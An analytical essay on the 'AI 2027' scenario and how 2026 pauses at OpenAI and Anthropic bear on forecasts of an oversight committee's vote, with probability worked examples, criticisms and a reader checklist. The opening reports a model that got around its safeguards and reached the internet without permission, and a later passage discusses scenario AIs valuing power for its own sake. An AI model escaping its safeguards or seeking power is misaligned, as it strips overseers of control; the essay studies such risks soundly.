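Two leading companies slowed down in 2026. Their own leaders made the decisions, without a joint committee of executives and officials. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company says this had a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that his company had delayed pretraining its next model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.)

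*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before using any new frontier-advancing model to research more capable ones.

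| | Slowing down in *AI 2027* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ten executives and officials | Company leaders | Company leaders |
| What prompts the decision | Suspicious test results, then a leak | A model that got past its safeguards | A wish to meet a higher standard |
| What stops | Use of the newest system inside the company | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Pretraining of a model that doesn't exist yet |

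Governments played a smaller part than they do in the story. The White House accord that company heads signed in September was voluntary, and two months later the companies were still asking for common rules. Amodei wanted a federal law that would set a minimum and let states go further, and OpenAI wanted shared standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. Lotz writes that states had led regulation until then and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

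None of this refutes a vote in October 2027. In the scenario, the White House creates the Oversight Committee only after the leak that month, so the absence of one in 2026 fits the scenario. The pauses do count against the simpler belief that no leading company would ever slow down on its own with rivals close behind. In Intelligence Rising, no team ever delayed its most advanced AI over an immediate safety concern, so the players were less cautious on this point than two real companies.

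Suppose a panel had given a 45% chance that the committee votes to slow down. If it thinks the real pauses were twice as likely in a world where the committee would slow down as in one where it wouldn't, it should raise its forecast to 62%. If it thinks they were only 1.2 times as likely, it should raise its forecast to just under 50%. The smaller ratio seems more reasonable for Anthropic's delay, because a chief executive can end a six-week delay whenever he likes and his staff keep the models they already use, whereas committee members who vote to stop using Agent-4 give up a system that does much of the company's work.

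The pauses may change the chance of a committee vote more than they change the likely result. A leader willing to stop on his own may settle the matter before any official hears of it. In the earlier chain, warning signs led to a committee vote 70% of the time. If the panel cuts that to 40%, the overall chance of a vote falls from 14% to 8%.

Amodei's essays also show how quickly a profile can go out of date. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the industry must improve its models more slowly. A profile from that spring would have missed this. A profile that listed him only as favouring a slowdown would also mislead. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as still calling a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must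 not build it first. Amodei adds that his company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. On the Oversight Committee, he might vote for a short delay and against shelving Agent-4.

The OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that governs safety practices across OpenAI. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, sits on the committee and on the foundation's board. In lectures published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argued that developers should probably slow down now. He spoke only for himself, and one member's view doesn't reveal how his colleagues would vote. But a panel that wanted to move from fictional members to real ones could start with the committee's powers and membership.

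### Criticisms and replies

Many readers of a detailed story think it more likely than its authors do, which is the conjunction error again. Lifland gave an example on AXRP. In *AI 2027*, the AIs come to value for their own sake the things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining power. He recalled that the authors had given this only a 10% or 20% chance, and said that any exact goal they named would have been unlikely. This is a fair defence, because the authors had to give the AIs some goal, and a vague story would be impossible to check. But readers see the story first and may never see the probability, so the authors could print it beside the event.

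The same thing can happen with dates. thezvi accepts that superintelligence might arrive in 2027 but worries that some people now treat this as the baseline. He advises against any plan that fails if it comes that soon or if it comes later.

Another complaint is that an accident, an election or a frightened chief executive can stop a trend that looks steady on a graph, as OpenAI's pause in September did for a while. The AI Futures Project has dealt with this by narrowing its claim. Since August 2026, it has forecast the dates of AI milestones on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that this is more informative than guessing how much people will slow down, and admits that the group hadn't been clear about it before.

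The change makes the technical forecast easier to interpret, but it removes the human decision that this kind of scenario is about. A reader who wants to know what will happen has to account for how likely each choice is. Suppose there is a 60% chance of an AI that can replace human researchers by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If a serious slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance of such an AI is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

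Critics also object that presenting only two endings obscures many others. Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the scenario's first page that it depicts one of many possible futures. They have also offered prizes for alternatives and published later scenarios of their own, which helps, but readers still tend to discuss the original two endings. The slowdowns of 2026 fit neither ending, because companies chose limited pauses and kept competing.

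Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. This is a good argument against quoting one probability of catastrophe as though nobody could change it, but it is much weaker against a scenario with a branch point, where the panel gives one probability of losing control if the committee continues and another if it slows down. The difference between the two shows how much the panel thinks the choice matters.

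Publishing a forecast can change what decision-makers do. If a panel gives a 60% chance of a vote to continue and the forecast frightens two voters into voting to slow down, the panel will look wrong even if it was right about what they would have done otherwise. Publication could also have the opposite effect if an executive reads that his rivals are bound to race and decides to race first.

The AI Futures Project isn't neutral about the choice. Its November update called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. The next month Lifland called Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough, and urged a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. People who want a slowdown have a reason to publish alarming forecasts. But the group publishes its models, and in 2025 it moved its dates later when the evidence supported doing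 so. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again, after AI improved at programming faster than the group had expected.

It's hard to tell whether the scenario influenced the decisions of 2026. The first reason Amodei gave for slowing down was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer, which he could see at his own company without reading any forecast. A panel that worries about its own influence can make two estimates, one assuming the decision-makers never see the forecast and one assuming they do. It can also leave a sealed copy of the forecast with someone outside the panel until after the vote.

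### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any scenario that depends on a few people's choice:

- Does it state probabilities, both for each main step and for the whole story? *AI 2027* gives none for the committee's vote.
- Does it name the decision rule? Look for who votes, what majority they need, what happens in a tie and who can overrule them.
- Which branches has nobody written? Look for a probability of "something else", and think of a simple alternative yourself, such as a chief executive who pauses before any committee meets.
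- How independent is the panel? Check whether its members share an outlook, and whether the same people wrote the forecast, graded it and campaign for one of the outcomes.
- Which early signs would change the forecast, and in which direction?

For a vote like the one on Agent-4, a reader at the end of 2026 could watch for these signs:

| Early sign | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic extends its delay well beyond January 2027 | Company leaders are more willing to slow down on their own |
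| A law gives officials a say in how companies use new systems internally | A joint committee is more likely to vote |
| One American company pulls several months ahead of the others | Slowing down would cost the leader less, as long as China isn't close behind |
| China merges its leading AI projects | Officials will feel more pressure to continue |
| A company stops using a system that its staff depend on, without an incident to force it | A vote to slow down is more likely than the pauses of 2026 implied |
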